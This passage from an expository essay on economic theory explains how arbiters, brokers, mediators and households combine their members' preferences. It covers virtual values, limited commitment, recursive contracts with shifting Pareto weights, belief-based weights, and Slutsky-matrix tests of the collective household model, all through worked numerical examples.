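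Now suppose the drivers can refuse to consult the mediator, and would then toss their private coins and expect 2.5 each. The mediator has to give them an expected total of at least 5. Having both give way provides the highest total, 8, but each one-sided outcome must be at least as likely as both giving way. The mediator therefore does best by making the three jam-free outcomes equally likely, which gives the drivers an average total of 20/3 when there is no jam. To bring their overall total to 5, it has to avoid a jam with probability 3/4, so a jam happens with probability 1/4.

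All four outcomes are then equally likely, as if the drivers had tossed their own coins, so the mediator gains nothing from being consulted. One suitable set of multipliers gives each driver a Pareto weight of 3/20 and puts 1/10 on each temptation to push on when told to give way. Every outcome then scores 1. A jam's score comes from the mediator's own utility. A one-sided outcome gets 0.9 from the drivers' real utilities and 0.1 from the obedience term. When both give way, the drivers' real utilities contribute 1.2 and the obedience term subtracts 0.2.

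### When a party can lie about its value

With private information, the comparison is between a party's real situation and one it might pretend to be in. In an example from Myerson's lecture, an object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a possible buyer, with even odds in each case. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are eager to trade, and the $80 seller and the $20 buyer are reluctant. The obvious plan is to trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at a price halfway between the two values. Under this plan, an eager seller expects a profit of $30 if it is honest and $45 if it pretends to be reluctant.

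The mediator can remove the temptation to lie by sometimes blocking the trade when one party claims to be reluctant. In the best plan that treats both sides alike, two eager parties always trade at $50. If only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant party with no profit. An eager seller then expects $33.33 whether they lie or tell the truth. But one time in six, an eager party and a reluctant one miss a trade that could have made at least one of them better off.

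We can explain this by replacing the reluctant seller's value of $80 with a virtual value of $100. The extra $20 is a quarter of the difference between $80 and $0, which is the object's value to the kind of seller who might be lying. Trade with an eager buyer, who values the object at $100, then has a real gain of $20 but no virtual gain, so a rule that maximizes virtual gains can refuse it some of the time.

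### A broker that works for itself

Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a seller and a buyer who can trade only through a broker that wants to maximize its own profit. The broker can't keep the object. As in the bluffing game, the seller's and buyer's values are both uniform between 0 and 1.

The broker has to consider more than the two people in front of it. Suppose it makes trade slightly more likely for buyers with value b. It can charge them b for this, but any buyer with a higher value can now pretend to have value b, so the broker must leave all of those buyers with more rent. They make up a fraction 1 − b of possible buyers. The object is therefore worth only b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 to the broker when it sells to such a buyer. In the same way, buying from a seller with value s costs the broker 2s, because sellers with lower values could pretend to have value s. With other distributions,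 the two adjustments are

virtual value of the buyer = b − (1 − F(b))/f(b),

virtual cost of the seller = s + G(s)/g(s),

where F(b) and G(s) are the probabilities of a value below b and below s, and f and g are the densities.

The broker arranges a trade only if 2b − 1 is at least 2s, which means b must exceed s by at least 1/2. It can do this by offering the seller b − 1/2 and charging the buyer s + 1/2. If s is 0.1 and b is 0.8, the seller gets 0.3, the buyer pays 0.6, and the broker keeps 0.3. Each side's report affects whether it trades but not the price it faces, so both do best by reporting honestly.

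| Rule | Gap needed between b and s | Chance of trade | Expected total gains | Broker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade | any above 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Best rule that pays for itself | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | 0 |
| Broker's favourite rule | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

The rule in the first row needs a subsidy of 1/6, equal to the value of the trades. If the two ranges of values overlap and have no gaps, no rule can always produce efficient trade, keep both sides willing to take part and run without a subsidy. The second row is the rule from the bluffing game. The multiplier on its budget is 1/2, so a small outside subsidy would increase the total gains by half the amount of the subsidy. In the last row, the broker takes half of the remaining gains, and the seller and buyer expect 1/48 each.

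The broker's choices maximize a function that assigns b − s − 1/2 to a trade and 0 to no trade. An outsider who knew both values and watched which trades took place would think that every trade used up half a unit of something, but no party bears this cost. Arranging a trade costs the broker nothing, and its fee is 1 − (b − s) rather than a fixed 1/2. The fee is highest for trades that are only just worth arranging and falls to zero when the gap between b and s is largest.

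The arbiter can be one of the parties. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, study rules that maximize a weighted sum of two parties' expected payoffs, subject to honesty, willing participation and no outside money. If all the weight is on the seller and both values are uniform between 0 and 1, a seller with value s asks for (1 + s)/2. A seller with a value of 0.2 therefore asks for 0.6 and turns away a buyer with a value of 0.5. The weights are fixed and known, but applying them to the parties' real utilities would still predict the wrong trades, because the seller's plan depends on the buyer's real value, b, only through the virtual value 2b − 1.

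### Beliefs that look like tastes

Suppose the broker thinks both values are uniform between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The buyer's virtual value is now 2b − 2, and the seller's virtual cost is still 2s, so the broker requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least 1, which doubles its apparent cost of trading. If the object is worth 0.2 to the seller and 0.9 to the buyer, the broker would have arranged the trade under its earlier beliefs but now refuses.

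The composite has changed its choice only because the arbiter has changed its beliefs. Each party still values everything as it did before. What the seller and buyer believe about each other doesn't matter, since honesty is best for each of them whatever the other reports.

In Savage's framework, an agent has probabilities for events and utilities for outcomes, and changing the probabilities doesn't change the utilities. A person may leave an umbrella at home after hearing a better forecast, but the forecast doesn't make them like getting wet. The broker knows both values for certain by the time it decides, yet its earlier beliefs about them still determine whether it ranks trade above no trade, when they ought to be irrelevant.

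The broker chooses a rule before hearing any reports, and it picks the one that maximizes its expected profit. Its utility function is the same under both sets of beliefs, so its choices among rules are coherent. But an outsider sees the composite's choices among trades, and can fit a single utility function to them only while the broker's beliefs stay the same.

The size of the loss also depends on those beliefs. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if both values have uniform distributions, a profit-maximizing broker preserves at least half of the gains from efficient trade. The example above is a worst case, since 1/12 is half of 1/6. The paper also shows that stretching both ranges by the same factor leaves this proportion unchanged. Widening both ranges from [0, 1] to [0, 2] therefore doubles the apparent cost of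 trading without changing the fraction of the gains that is lost.

With other distributions the fraction that survives can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction is based on a buyer whose value is at least a, and exceeds any higher number x with probability a/x. A price of x then brings in x × a/x = a on average, so all such prices earn the same. The buyer's virtual value is therefore zero whatever the real value is. A broker that applied its usual rule would refuse every trade in which the seller gives up something of value, so the composite would seem not to care about the buyer at all.

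But hidden information doesn't always distort the choice. If the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is uniform between 3 and 4, the broker's rule requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least 2, which it always does. The broker therefore always arranges the trade, paying the seller 1 and charging the buyer 3. Similarly, Loertscher and Marx find that when two parties bargain and the ranges of their values are far enough apart, the outcome is efficient whatever the weights, and the weights affect only how the parties divide the gains.

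### Refusing a good trade

So far we have assumed that the arbiter can commit to its rule. Suppose the seller reports 0.4 and the buyer 0.8. Under the rule, the broker must refuse the trade, but it now knows from the reports that there is a gain of 0.4 to share. It could pay the seller 0.5, charge the buyer 0.7 and keep 0.2. If buyers expect the broker to do this, they will stop reporting high values, and the scheme will fail.

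One way to model such an arbiter is to let it choose only rules that it will want to follow later. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) does this for a designer who faces one agent with private information. It keeps the usual honesty and participation constraints and adds that the designer must be willing to carry out each step given what it has learned by then. How much the designer learns becomes part of the design, because a designer that knows less has fewer reasons to break its own rules.

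Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, show how an intermediary between a seller and a buyer can benefit from knowing less. The intermediary wants only to maximize the total gains, and it can't refuse a trade it believes is beneficial. The revelation principle fails here. If both sides reported their exact values, the intermediary would approve every trade with a positive gain, but trade that efficient isn't possible without a subsidy. Each side therefore reports only a range that contains its value, and the intermediary never needs more than a finite number of ranges.

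When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the intermediary can do no better than to ask each side whether its value is above or below 1/2. It arranges a trade at a price of 1/2 if the seller says "below" and the buyer says "above". If both say "below", each value averages 1/4, so the expected gain is zero and the intermediary loses nothing on average by refusing the trade. The expected total gains are 1/8, which is 89% of what it could achieve with full commitment.

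This composite no longer seems to charge a fixed cost for trading. It approves a trade that gains 0.1, between a seller at 0.45 and a buyer at 0.55, but refuses one that would gain 0.35, between a seller at 0.1 and a buyer at 0.45. The intermediary's aims are very simple, and its odd choices come from what it has to avoid knowing. Eilat and Pauzner's intermediary is benevolent, so their exact results don't carry over to a broker that wants profit, though it would face the same kind of temptation.

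An arbiter may also lack the power to refuse a trade. In *Optimal Mediation Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the mediator charges fees and recommends whether to trade, but the seller and buyer make the final decision. Only the seller knows the item's quality, which affects its value to the buyer. If a better item also costs the seller more, the mediator can keep both sides honest and obedient only by always recommending trade or never recommending it, so its advice is of no use to them.

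If the mediator has a veto, its most profitable rule is instead to approve a trade only if the quality is below some threshold, which is higher for keener buyers. If it has no veto but the seller's cost is the same for every quality, its most profitable rule is to approve a trade only if the quality is above a threshold. Every buyer in the model prefers higher quality, but an outsider might conclude that the first composite prefers poor goods and the second prefers good ones.

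### A broker that knows more

In the uniform example, the broker's information can remove the conflict between honesty and efficient trade. Zhang (2017), in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*, considers a broker that knows which third of the range from 0 to 1 contains each value. If the seller's value is in the lowest third and the buyer's in the highest, the broker buys at 1/3, sells at 2/3 and makes 1/3. It uses this profit to subsidize trade when both values are in the same third, which costs it 1/18 on average. In the remaining cases, either a fixed price is enough or trade would bring no gain. Every beneficial trade takes place, and the broker still expects a profit of 1/54. Knowing only which half contains each value wouldn't be enough, because the broker would then have no profitable case to fund the subsidy.

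A self-interested broker wouldn't choose this rule, since it can earn more by continuing to refuse some trades. Applying the virtual values within each third, we find that the broker requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by half the largest gain it still thinks possible. This is 1/6 if both values are in the same third, 1/3 if they are in neighbouring thirds and 1/2 if they are at opposite ends. The broker's expected profit rises from 0.042 to 0.068. The seller and buyer's combined expected gain also rises, from 0.042 to 0.059, because more trades take place. This agrees with Zhang's finding that traders can be better off with a better-informed broker.

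The composite now looks less consistent, though, to an outsider without the broker's information. It arranges a trade between a seller at 0.1 and a buyer at 0.5 but refuses one between a seller at 0.3 and a buyer at 0.7, although each trade would produce a total gain of 0.4.

### When someone else limits the menu

Many arbiters have somebody above them who can restrict what they offer. A government may regulate the policies an insurer sells, for example. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies a principal who can't talk to the final party, the agent, and has to act through a delegate with its own aims and information. The principal decides which menus the delegate may offer, the delegate picks one, and the agent chooses from it or walks away.

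They prove that the principal can achieve exactly those results that meet two requirements. Taking part and being honest must be worthwhile for the delegate on average, given what it expects of the agent. Both must also be worthwhile for the agent in every case, even after it learns the delegate's information. The second requirement is stricter because the menu can reveal what the delegate knows. A mediator that spoke to each side privately could keep the agent uncertain, as it did with the drivers on the bridge.

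The stricter requirement can rule out outcomes that a central mediator could arrange. Suppose two partners want to end a joint business, and the one who values it more should get all of it. If their values come from the same distribution and neither owns more than three-quarters, a central mediator can always arrange this without outside money. If one partner has to act as the delegate, no menus can achieve it, however the partners divide the ownership. A delegate with a low value would refuse to take part because it would expect to give up its share for too little.

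Restrictions can also disguise a delegate's tastes. In one of Thereze and Vaidya's applications, an organization buys supplies through a division that is too willing to spend. Under fairly standard assumptions, the organization does best to let the division offer any menu it likes up to a cap. Divisions that see a modest benefit in the purchase then act as they would without the cap, while all those that see a large benefit offer the same menu. Someone who sees only the purchases can't tell whether a division wants slightly more than the cap allows or far more.

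In another application, a manufacturer sells through a shop that could also keep the product for itself. If the shop's and the customer's values are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a shop that values the product at 0.6 would ask the customer for 0.8 if free to set the price. The manufacturer can prevent this with an agreement that ties the resale price to what the shop pays and a promise to buy back unsold stock for 1/2. The shop then resells at 0.6, and the manufacturer earns as much as it could from an auction that included both the shop and the customer. But the product goes back to the manufacturer when neither of them values it at more than 1/2, even if one of them would have bought it for less.

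## Choices over time and weights that record past promises

So far, each composite has faced its choices one at a time. But a component may be able to leave later, just as an employee can resign on any day, so the arbiter has to keep making it worthwhile to stay. The arbiter can now also use promises to do this. A component with a good offer elsewhere may stay today in return for a better deal next year. By then the offer may be gone, but the arbiter still has to keep its promise.

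### How a promise becomes a weight

Suppose a unit of utility next period is worth β units now, where β is between 0 and 1. The component stays in period t only if

u(x_t) + βu(x_{t+1}) + β²u(x_{t+2}) + … ≥ r_t,

where r_t is what it would get by leaving in that period. (If the future is uncertain, the later terms are expected values.) Every period has a constraint of this kind, with its own multiplier λ_t.

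The usual methods for planning over time assume that only the past limits what the planner can do today. Here the future does too, because what the component accepts today depends on what the arbiter will do later. Marcet and Marimon (1998), in *Recursive Contracts*, solve this problem by keeping a running total of the multipliers. The component's utility in period 3 helps to meet the constraint for period 3, but it also helps to meet those for periods 1 and 2, when the component was looking forward to it. In the Lagrangian it is therefore multiplied by λ_1 + λ_2 + λ_3, plus any weight the component had at the start. Utility in period 4 collects λ_4 as well. If w_t is the component's weight at the start of period t, then

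w_{t+1} = w_t + λ_t,

and the arbiter uses the new weight, w_{t+1}, for its choice in period t and carries it forward. It can forget how the weight arose. In the published version, *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019), they describe these totals as a summary of previous commitments, which serve as the weights in the problem that remains.

A component that threatens to leave therefore gains in the period of the threat and in many later periods. The arbiter usually gives up less this way than by giving the whole reward at once, because each extra part of the reward given in a single period is worth less to the component than the part before it.

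How long a multiplier affects the objective depends on how far its constraint extends into the future. In Marcet and Marimon's model of taxation, people invest this year if they expect low taxes next year. That constraint covers only one year ahead, so its multiplier affects the government's objective next year and then drops out.

### A partnership with a passing offer

Cole and Kubler apply the method to a repeated version of the pie example, with a new pie to divide in every period and the same logarithmic utilities. At the start, refusing is worth as much to the component as a fifth of every pie. Once the parties have agreed, the component has an even chance in every period, including the first, of getting an outside offer worth two-thirds of every pie from then on. In a period without such an offer, leaving is worth almost nothing. The arbiter can bind itself to a plan, but the component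 can leave at any time.

As in the single division, the good offer raises the component's weight to 2. The constraint never requires a higher weight after that, so the component keeps two-thirds in every later period, including those when it has no offer.

The component's share before the first good offer depends on β. If β is 1/2, the share is only 1.8%. The component accepts this, although it could have had a fifth elsewhere, because it also expects two-thirds later.

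| Period | Good offer? | Multiplier | Component's weight | Component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 3 | Yes | 1.98 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 4 | No | 0 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 2 | 66.7% |

The composite divides the pie very differently in periods 2 and 4, even though the pie, the parties' tastes and the component's alternatives are the same in both.

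### When either party can leave

The component's weight never falls in this example, because only the component can leave. Koeppl (2014), in *Dynamic Contracts*, finds the same pattern when an insurer that is bound by the contract covers a household that can quit. The household's consumption rises whenever it must to keep the household from quitting, and otherwise stays the same. Once the household has received its highest possible income, its consumption never changes again. The weights in a composite like this shift for a while and then stay fixed.

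If both parties can leave, the weights can move in both directions. Suppose two farmers, Asha and Ben, harvest a total of 1 each year. Four years in ten, Asha harvests 0.9 and Ben 0.1. In another four the amounts are reversed, and in the other two each harvests 0.5. Their utilities are again logarithmic, next year counts half as much as this year, and either farmer can permanently stop sharing.

Asha and Ben would both like to agree in advance to eat 0.5 each every year, but whoever harvested 0.9 would do better to quit. The best arrangement that treats them alike and that both will keep to lets the lucky farmer eat about 0.6 and hand over 0.3. Suppose Asha has a lucky year and then they have an equal one. Neither is tempted to quit in the equal year, so the division stays the same. Asha eats 0.6 again, and Ben hands over 0.1 although they harvested the same amount. If we set Ben's weight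 at 1, Asha's is about 1.5 until Ben has a lucky year, when it falls to about 0.7.

Ben's payment looks like a loan repayment. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall note this resemblance to debt in *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, which shows that a simple updating rule describes efficient insurance between two households. The published version, *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002), tests the theory on data from three Indian villages. The theory fully explains how households' consumption responds to income over time, which supports the idea that promises like Ben's affect what people consume. It does not fully explain how consumption is distributed across households.

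More patient farmers can do better. If next year counted for 60% as much as this year, neither would quit an equal split. Kocherlakota, in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, proves that if the parties can sustain some arrangement that shares risk fully, every efficient arrangement eventually shares risk fully, and the weights then stop changing. Koeppl shows that if the parties can't sustain such an arrangement, the weights keep changing forever.

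### Is this incoherent?

The composite is incoherent if we judge each choice only by the options available at the time. In period 2 of the partnership, it gives the component 1.8% of the pie when it could have given 66.7%. In period 4, it gives 66.7% when it could have given 1.8%. No ranking of ways to divide the pie fits both choices.

The arbiter, however, made one plan at the start for what to do after every possible series of offers. It chose the plan that was best for itself among those the component would keep to, and it never departs from that plan. Its choices among whole plans can still violate independence, for the reasons given earlier. We can also restore consistency by describing each situation more fully. "No offer, with a weight of 0.018" and "no offer, with a weight of 2" are different situations, and whenever either one recurs, the composite makes the same choice as before.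 Where the frontier is flat, the description must also include the result of Cole and Kubler's lottery.

The weight is a single number that follows a rule, so someone who knows the parties' utilities and sees the offers can calculate it in advance and check whether the composite acts as predicted. If the component's share fell back to 1.8% in period 4, the theory would be wrong. Relying on the weight therefore differs from the move that emptied the dinner guest's preferences of content, though the two may seem alike.

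Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, argues that the form of the dependence on history can also distinguish a lack of commitment from other obstacles to sharing risk, such as private information. In Koeppl's comparison, consumption may keep fluctuating within a stable range when both parties can leave. When the insurer is bound to its promises but can't see the household's income, it has to reward honest reports with future benefits and punish claims of bad luck with future losses. In Koeppl's model, the household then almost certainly ends up impoverished.

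### Can an outsider exploit the composite?

The stamp collector with circular preferences paid for a series of swaps that left her where she began. Shifting weights seem to allow the same exploitation. Suppose the partnership owns a ticket to next year's cup final, which the component would enjoy. For a small fee, an outsider offers to swap it for an opera ticket, which the arbiter would enjoy. In period 2 the component has little weight, so the composite pays. In period 3 the good offer arrives, the component's weight jumps to 2, and the composite pays again to get the cup final ticket back. The outsider could do this only once to the partnership, because its weights rise and then stop changing, but might do it for years to the farmers, whose weights go back and forth.

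The outsider's scheme relies on the arbiter planning poorly. The arbiter knows in period 2 that a good offer may come. If the outsider will swap the tickets at any time, the arbiter can wait until just before the events and pay at most one fee. If the outsider will swap only now, the fee may turn out to be wasted, but only in the sense that insurance is wasted when the house doesn't burn down.

The running example gives a harder case for the composite. In it, a is worth 10 to the arbiter and 0 to the component, b is worth 4 and 5, and c is worth 0 and 12. The component's reservation level is 5. Suppose the composite holds a gamble that gives b on heads and c on tails, and an outsider offers to replace b with a for a small fee. The component agrees because it would still expect 6, and the arbiter pays because its own expected utility rises from 2 to 5. If the coin lands heads, the composite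 now prefers b to a, because the component would refuse a. It pays a second fee to change back and ends up with b, having paid twice. If the coin lands tails, it gets c, having paid once. Either way, it would have been better off refusing the first swap.

This argument relies on consequentialism, which *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) defines as ignoring the history in the decision tree. Machina rejects that assumption in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), arguing that a person has already borne the risk of the outcome that didn't happen, and that this can properly affect what they want now. Someone who chose a gamble partly for what it offered on tails has no reason to forget this when the coin lands heads. They can stick to their original choice and turn down the second swap.

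This reply is disputable for an individual, because it is hard to see why a possibility that is gone should still matter. It is much more convincing for a composite. The component gave up its right to refuse a in return for an even chance of c, and it has had that chance. If the agreement still binds the component after heads, the composite keeps a, and the arbiter has no reason to pay the second fee. If the agreement doesn't bind it, the component was always going to refuse a on heads, and an arbiter that understood this would not have paid the first fee. The outsider can collect both fees only from an arbiter that is wrong about whether the component is bound.

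### What the arbiter gains by starting again

The arbiter may be the one who wants to forget its past promises. In period 4 of the partnership, the good offer has gone, and the component would now stay for almost nothing. Marcet and Marimon interpret time inconsistency, the temptation to abandon a plan that was best when it was made, as the temptation to reset the accumulated multipliers to zero. They take full commitment to mean that the planner keeps the weights its plan produces.

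The arbiter has a strong incentive to break its promise. Suppose it resets the weight once, without warning, and the component still trusts its later promises. The arbiter can then keep almost the whole pie until the next good offer, and a third of each pie after that. With β at 1/2, this is worth as much to the arbiter as 69% of every pie, compared with 33% if it keeps its promise.

The arbiter can't expect to do this repeatedly. A component that foresees the reset will want its reward at once, while it still has the good offer. If it expects less than about a fifth of the pie in periods without an offer, even all of today's pie won't keep it, and the arbiter loses its partner the first time a good offer comes. An arbiter that can't bind itself may therefore do worse than one that can, even though it has more freedom in every period.

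A court could hold the arbiter to its plan. Without a court, the component can threaten to leave for good if the arbiter ever breaks its promise. Suppose the arbiter could take the whole pie when it broke the promise, and being on its own afterwards would be worth as much to it as a share r of every later pie. With β at 1/2, it keeps the promise as long as r is no more than 1/9. If the next period counts for nine-tenths as much as this one, it keeps the promise for any r up to about 0.29.

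Koeppl shows that threats of this kind are enough to support any feasible arrangement that gives both sides, in every period, at least what they would get by separating permanently. No court has to intervene, because once each side expects the other to contribute nothing, its best response is to contribute nothing too. But the parties might not carry out the threat, since after a breach both would gain by starting again on new terms. An arbiter that expects to be forgiven has less reason to keep its word. Koeppl raises a related doubt about markets, where it isn't clear who would exclude a defaulter from all future trade.

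### Weights that follow beliefs

Weights can also shift when nobody threatens to leave and no arbiter has aims of its own. In Critch and Russell's example, the machine that gave the whole cake to whoever had correctly guessed its colour was serving both parties as well as it could. They prove that a Pareto-optimal policy for such a machine starts with some weight for each party and multiplies it by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has since observed. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party.

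Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given red a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so those become their weights. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets it all.

The shift takes longer when Alice and Bob disagree less. Suppose Alice thinks each cake in a series has a 60% chance of being red, and Bob thinks 40%. If the first cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 1.5 times Bob's. The machine gives her a whole cake only if her weight is more than twice his, so it splits the first cake. If the second is also red, the ratio rises to 2.25 and she gets all of it. If the third is green, the ratio falls back to 1.5 and they share it.

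This composite is coherent in an unusual way. Critch and Russell imagine a coin, with odds given by the starting weights, that determines whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs about the world are true. The Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that would be best for a single agent that didn't know how the coin had landed and cared about Alice's utility in her world and Bob's in his. As the agent sees more, it revises its estimate of the coin, and the revised probabilities are the shifting weights. Critch (2017) cautions in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that this process resembles learning algebraically but means something quite different. Alice gains weight when the cake is red because she has won a bet, and the color is no evidence that she deserves more.

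Like the arbiter's promises, the bet needs enforcement. Bob agreed to the policy because he expected a green cake, but he would rather split the cake once he sees that it is red. Critch and Russell accept that their proposal depends on the parties still being willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

An observer who sees a component's weight rise can often tell whether differing beliefs or better alternatives caused it. If the parties agreed about how likely an event was, their beliefs give no reason for the weights to move when it happens. A good job offer can still move them, because it improves the recipient's alternatives. The colour of a cake doesn't improve anyone's alternatives, so if the weights respond to it, differing beliefs are the likely cause.

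The size of the change is another clue. Here is how the component's weight changes in the partnership if it gets the good offer, and how it would change under Critch and Russell's rule after news of an event that the component had considered twice as likely as the arbiter had. The arbiter's weight is fixed at 1.

| Weight before | After the good offer | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
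| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

The offer raises any lower weight to 2, so the earlier weight no longer matters. Koeppl calls this "amnesia". The news doubles the component's existing weight, so earlier differences persist. A single change from 1 to 2 fits both explanations, so an observer would need to see components with different starting weights to tell them apart. Some events also change weights in both ways. If a component was more confident than the arbiter that it would get a good offer, and the offer comes, it would gain weight both because its alternatives improved and because it was right.

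Even clear evidence that outside offers change the weights wouldn't show that the arbiter is selfish. The planner in Marcet and Marimon's partnership example cares about every member but still has to raise the weight of anyone who would otherwise leave.

### Paying for a better alternative

A component can look for outside offers, which we have so far treated as luck. An employee who doesn't intend to move may still spend working hours applying for other jobs, because an offer will bring a raise. *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats* (Marimon and Rendahl, 2009) models a partner who decides in each period how much of the partners' joint resources to put into outside activities and how much to leave for sharing. The investment reduces what they have to share now and improves the offers that partner may receive later. The contract can't depend on this choice, so the partner invests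 too much.

A variant of the pie example shows why. Suppose a component gets a fifth of each pie and could use up half of this period's pie to secure a permanent offer worth two-thirds of a pie. Halving the pie lowers its utility this period by log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1/2, its larger share in all later periods adds log(10/3), or about 1.20, so it goes ahead. The arbiter loses half of its slice now and more than half in every later period, and the partnership has destroyed half a pie only to change how it divides the rest. This choice would not maximize any weighted sum of the two utilities.

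A component that already had more than a third of the pie wouldn't find the investment worthwhile. So the arbiter would do better to offer slightly more than a third from the start, if it saw the danger and the component believed the offer would last.

Marimon and Rendahl find that the waste eventually stops. Each time the partner gets a better outside offer, the other party matches it, so the partner's share grows. With a larger share, the partner bears more of the cost of the waste, and since outside offers can't improve without limit, seeking another eventually isn't worth it. Under some simplifying assumptions, this happens after finitely many renegotiations, and from then on the partner puts everything into the partnership. Marimon and Rendahl contrast this with an earlier model of marriage by Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak, in which spouses also sacrifice joint gains for future bargaining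 power but there is no repeated renegotiation to end the waste.

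## Households as a test of shifting weights

To test whether a composite's weights shift, an outsider needs to see its choices in many different circumstances. Governments collect such records on couples by regularly surveying what thousands of households buy and how long each spouse works, while prices, wages and divorce laws change. Economists have therefore tested households for a single utility function more closely than any other composite agent.

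### One spouse's utility and a floor for the other

Most of the tests use the collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori proposed in 1988. It assumes that a couple's decisions are Pareto efficient and leaves open how the couple reaches them. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, write the couple's problem in this form:

choose purchases to maximize u_B, subject to u_A ≥ ū_A and total spending ≤ x,

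where x is the couple's income. This is the arbiter's problem again, with spouse B as the arbiter and ū_A as the reservation level of spouse A. Under the usual assumptions about tastes, the multiplier on A's floor acts as a weight, μ, and the couple's purchases maximize μu_A + u_B. We could also maximize A's utility subject to a floor for B and get the same purchases, so the model can't tell us which spouse is in charge.

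If μ never changed, the couple would be indistinguishable from one person with the utility function μu_A + u_B. Economists call this the unitary model. In the collective model, μ can depend on prices, income and "distribution factors", which affect the spouses' bargaining power but not their tastes or their joint budget. Examples include divorce laws and each spouse's share of the couple's income.

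### How prices expose a shifting weight

Surveys usually record only what a couple buys in total. To look for a shifting weight in these totals, economists use the Slutsky matrix. Its entry s_ij is the rate at which purchases of good i change when the price of good j rises and the household gets just enough extra income to afford its old basket. If g_i is the quantity of good i that the household buys and p_j is the price of good j, then

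s_ij = ∂g_i/∂p_j + g_j × ∂g_i/∂x.

For a single consumer, s_ij always equals s_ji. Let E be the least money the consumer needs to reach a given level of utility. If the price of books rises by a cent, E rises by a cent for every book the consumer buys, so the derivative of E with respect to the price of books is the number of books. The rate at which book purchases change with the price of tools is therefore a second derivative of E. The rate at which tool purchases change with the price of books is the same second derivative, taken in the other order, so the two are equal.

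A couple with a fixed weight also has a symmetric matrix, because it behaves like a single consumer. If the weight responds to prices and income, each price change has an additional effect, and the chain rule gives

s_ij = σ_ij + (∂g_i/∂μ) × (∂μ/∂p_j + g_j × ∂μ/∂x).

Here σ_ij, the response with the weight held fixed, is symmetric. In the product that follows, the first factor depends only on which good the couple buys and the second only on which price changed. The matrix of these products therefore has rank at most one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. A change in the weight can only move the couple along their Pareto frontier, which is a single curve however many goods there are.

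Suppose Mia and Leo have $10,000 a year to spend and start with equal shares. Each spends half of their share on food. Mia spends 40% of hers on books and 10% on tools, while Leo spends 10% on books and 40% on tools. If the price of tools rises relative to food, living alone becomes less attractive to Leo, so he accepts a smaller share. Say a 1% rise moves $20 from his share to Mia's. She spends $8 of it on books and $2 on tools, while he would have spent $2 on books and $8 on tools, so $6 of the couple's spending moves from tools to books.

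The table shows how their purchases change, in dollars at the original prices, when one price rises by 1% and they are compensated. The figures in brackets are for a fixed weight.

| Price that rises | Food | Books | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −25 (−25) | 6.5 (12.5) | 18.5 (12.5) |
| Books | 12.5 (12.5) | −18.75 (−18.75) | 6.25 (6.25) |
| Tools | 12.5 (12.5) | 12.25 (6.25) | −24.75 (−18.75) |

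A higher price for tools raises book purchases by $12.25, but a higher price for books raises tool purchases by only $6.25. No single consumer with a utility function would respond like this. Even so, in every row the differences from the fixed-weight figures are a multiple of the same three numbers, 0, 6 and −6.

Browning and colleagues also report a converse, which Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland proved in 2006. Suppose smooth demands satisfy the budget constraint, don't change when all prices and income rise in proportion, and have a Slutsky matrix of this form, with σ also meeting the usual sign conditions. Then some efficient couple could have produced them, at least for small changes in prices and income. So the collective model has no other implications for total purchases that a local test could check.

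### Counting the deciders

A household with T deciders has T − 1 weights, measured relative to the last person's, and each can add one to the rank of the departure. If a couple with a teenager shows a departure of rank two, that suggests the teenager has a say, because an efficient household with only two deciders can't produce it. But a departure of rank one doesn't show that the teenager has no say, because two weights may affect purchases in the same way and so count as one. If Mia and Leo had identical tastes, moving $20 from one to the other wouldn't change what the household buys.

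The rank condition also needs data on enough goods. Browning and colleagues note that it excludes nothing when there are at least as many deciders as goods. For a couple, testing it takes at least five goods. With two goods, the matrix is always symmetric because spending has to add up and only relative prices matter. With three or four, the matrix can be asymmetric, but a single rank-one term can account for any asymmetry. Mia and Leo's purchases of three or four goods can therefore refute the unitary model, but they can't test whether the asymmetry has the form that two efficient deciders would produce. Surveys record hundreds of goods, but economists usually group them into a few broad categories before estimating anything.

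### Factors that change only bargaining power

In a survey from a single year, all households may face much the same prices, which rules out the Slutsky test. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, show what economists can test without price changes. Under the unitary model, distribution factors have no effect on what a household with a given income buys. Under the collective model they can have one, but only through μ. The effect of factor z_k on good i is

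∂g_i/∂z_k = (∂g_i/∂μ) × (∂μ/∂z_k).

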